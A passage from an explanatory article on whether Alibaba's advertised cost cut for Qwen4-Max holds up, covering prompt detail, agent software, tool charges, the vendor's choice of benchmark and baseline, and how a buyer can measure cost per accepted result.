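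Shorter reasoning could increase the saving, but by less than in an agent task, where a model that takes fewer steps also reduces its input. Here the customer still sends the same 2,000 tokens of input. If Qwen4-Max wrote 24 percent less, the total cost would fall by 35 percent, and if it wrote 35 percent less, by 39 percent.

AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model that cuts task costs* (2026) gives the price of cached input, $0.075 per million tokens, as the input price. Fresh input costs 20 times as much, so a buyer who used the wrong figure would estimate the cost of the short request at 0.375 cents, a little over half the real amount.

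For longer jobs, the way a customer describes the task can affect its cost as much as a price cut. Smékal gave Kimi K3 the same programming tasks with different amounts of detail. Reducing a full specification to a short account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7 percent, with no measurable change in the success rate. On one task the cost rose by 115 percent. A 29.7 percent rise would cancel almost all of a 25 percent price cut, since 0.75 × 1.297 is 0.97.

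Longer descriptions are not always better value, though. Removing the list of edge cases or the success criteria barely changed the cost, but without concrete examples of what the finished program should do, the agent took about 7 percent more turns. The level of detail also mattered less at high reasoning effort. The most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort, but 1.61 times as much at maximum effort, probably because the model reasoned at length whatever the prompt contained.

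Cost per task also depends on the software that runs the agent, which controls which files are sent, when the history is compressed and when the agent stops. Kapoor and colleagues found that this software strongly affects both cost and accuracy, but comparisons between models often ignore it. Only two of the nine benchmarks in their study had earlier results for at least four of the models with the same agent software. A customer whose software differs from Alibaba's could see a larger or smaller saving than 60 percent, even on identical tasks.

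### Waiting time and tool charges

The cost per task does not include the customer's time. Artificial Analysis puts the September version of Qwen3.8-Max at 43.3 minutes per Intelligence Index task, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes for similar models. Qwen4-Max should be quicker because it writes less. Its 105,000 output tokens per task would take about 27 minutes at the old model's speed, and about 18 minutes at the 100 tokens per second that DoNews reported at the end of November. Both estimates leave out the time tools take.

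If someone earning $60 an hour had to sit and wait, saving 26 minutes would be worth $26, almost four times the roughly $7 saved on the API charge. Most people would do something else in the meantime, and a job that runs overnight keeps nobody waiting. Speed matters most when a person has to respond at several points during the task.

Tool charges can also shrink the saving. A reseller listed web searches for Qwen3.8-Max at one cent each in August. If the price is the same for Qwen4-Max, one search raises the cost of the short request above from 0.88 to 1.88 cents on the old model and from 0.66 to 1.66 cents on the new one, which reduces the saving from 25 to 12 percent. Search charges have less effect on the saving for long tasks. With 50 searches per task, the Work360 averages would become $4.93 and $2.17, and the saving would still be 56 percent. A model that took fewer steps might also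 make fewer searches, which would save a little more.

### The vendor's choice of test and baseline

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between two models. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, tested Qwen3.8-Max on ComplexConstraints, a benchmark of professional instructions that depend on one another. Qwen3.8-Max scored 45.5 percent and cost $119 for the whole test, while GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 50.5 percent and cost $367. Qwen3.8-Max therefore cost about 64 percent less per point.

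The same Qwen model cost two to four times as much per solved task as GPT-5.6 Sol on the ten programming tasks in TrueFoundry's *We checked Alibaba's math*. The two results could both be right, since the tasks were different and the effort settings may have been too. But a vendor advertising either model could have picked the test that favored it.

Quality varies between tests as well. Qwen3.8-Max beat Qwen3.7-Max by 12 points on ComplexConstraints, but on Antidote, where experts judge answers to real questions, it had an Elo rating of 990, compared with 1,052 for the older model. With that gap, experts would prefer the newer model's answer about 41 percent of the time. A company with similar questions would have paid more per task after the upgrade and received worse answers.

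Alibaba also measured the fall from an expensive baseline, Qwen3.8-Max. In August, that model cost about 2.1 times as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max on the Intelligence Index. If the same ratio applied to Work360, a task on Qwen3.7-Max would have cost about $2.12, and Qwen4-Max's $1.67 would be only 21 percent lower. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from one test to another, but it suggests that much of the 60 percent fall reversed an increase from three months earlier.

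Alibaba still had good reason to use Qwen3.8-Max as the baseline. It was the current flagship, and most customers considering the new model were probably comparing the two. Qwen3.7-Max was cheaper partly because it did less work on each task, and its results were much worse.

### How a buyer can measure cost per accepted result

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing both models on its own work. It should choose tasks from its recent records, including the long and awkward ones, and decide what counts as acceptable before seeing any results. Both models should get the same instructions, tools and spending limit. Reviewers should not know which model produced each result.

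*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) offers a practical design, running each of 40 tasks three times and counting any run that exceeds the time limit as a failure. It calculates cost from the recorded tokens of each kind at the provider's published prices, counting reasoning as output. It also calculates what the runs would have cost without caching, which helps a buyer see how much of a saving depends on the cache.

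The buyer then adds up everything spent on a model, including failed runs, and divides by the number of results the reviewers accepted:

**cost per accepted result = (API charges + tool charges + checking time) / accepted results**

For example, 120 runs of Qwen4-Max at the Work360 average would cost about $200, and checking them at $20 each would add $2,400. If the reviewers accepted 64, each accepted result would cost about $40.63. If the company repairs nearly acceptable work and counts it as accepted, the total should also include the cost of those repairs.

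Testing both models in this way would take 240 runs and cost about $730 in API charges and $4,800 in checking. A smaller first test can show whether the full test is worthwhile. A buyer who mainly wants the average would do better with more tasks and fewer repeats, such as 120 tasks run once, because a wider selection is more likely to include the expensive ones. Repeated runs are needed only to measure how much the cost of the same task varies.

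The buyer can resample the tasks to see how much of a difference between the models could be due to chance. With 40 tasks, a computer draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in cost per accepted result. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the differences gives a range of plausible values. Each time the computer draws a task, it has to include all of that task's runs, because three runs of one task provide less information about the company's work than single runs of three different tasks.

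Trial runs also help with budgeting. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and effort setting, then made one 11-cent run of a fifth task. The median error in predicting that task's cost at other settings was 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without the trial run. To cover the actual cost in 90 percent of settings, a buyer would need to budget 1.9 times the prediction. Asking the agent for an estimate is less reliable. Bai and colleagues found that models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use, and were systematically too low.

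The company should record the success rate, effort setting, token limit, software version and date with the result. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* also recommends stating what a failure costs and how the testers treated invalid runs. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether a change in cost came from the model or from the test.

If prices change, the buyer can recalculate the cost per task from the saved token counts without running the test again. A change to the model is harder to notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling customers, so it is worth repeating a few tasks occasionally. Customers on the Token Plan also need to record credits per task, in case Alibaba changes the credit rate, as Kowalski reported it did for the preview model.
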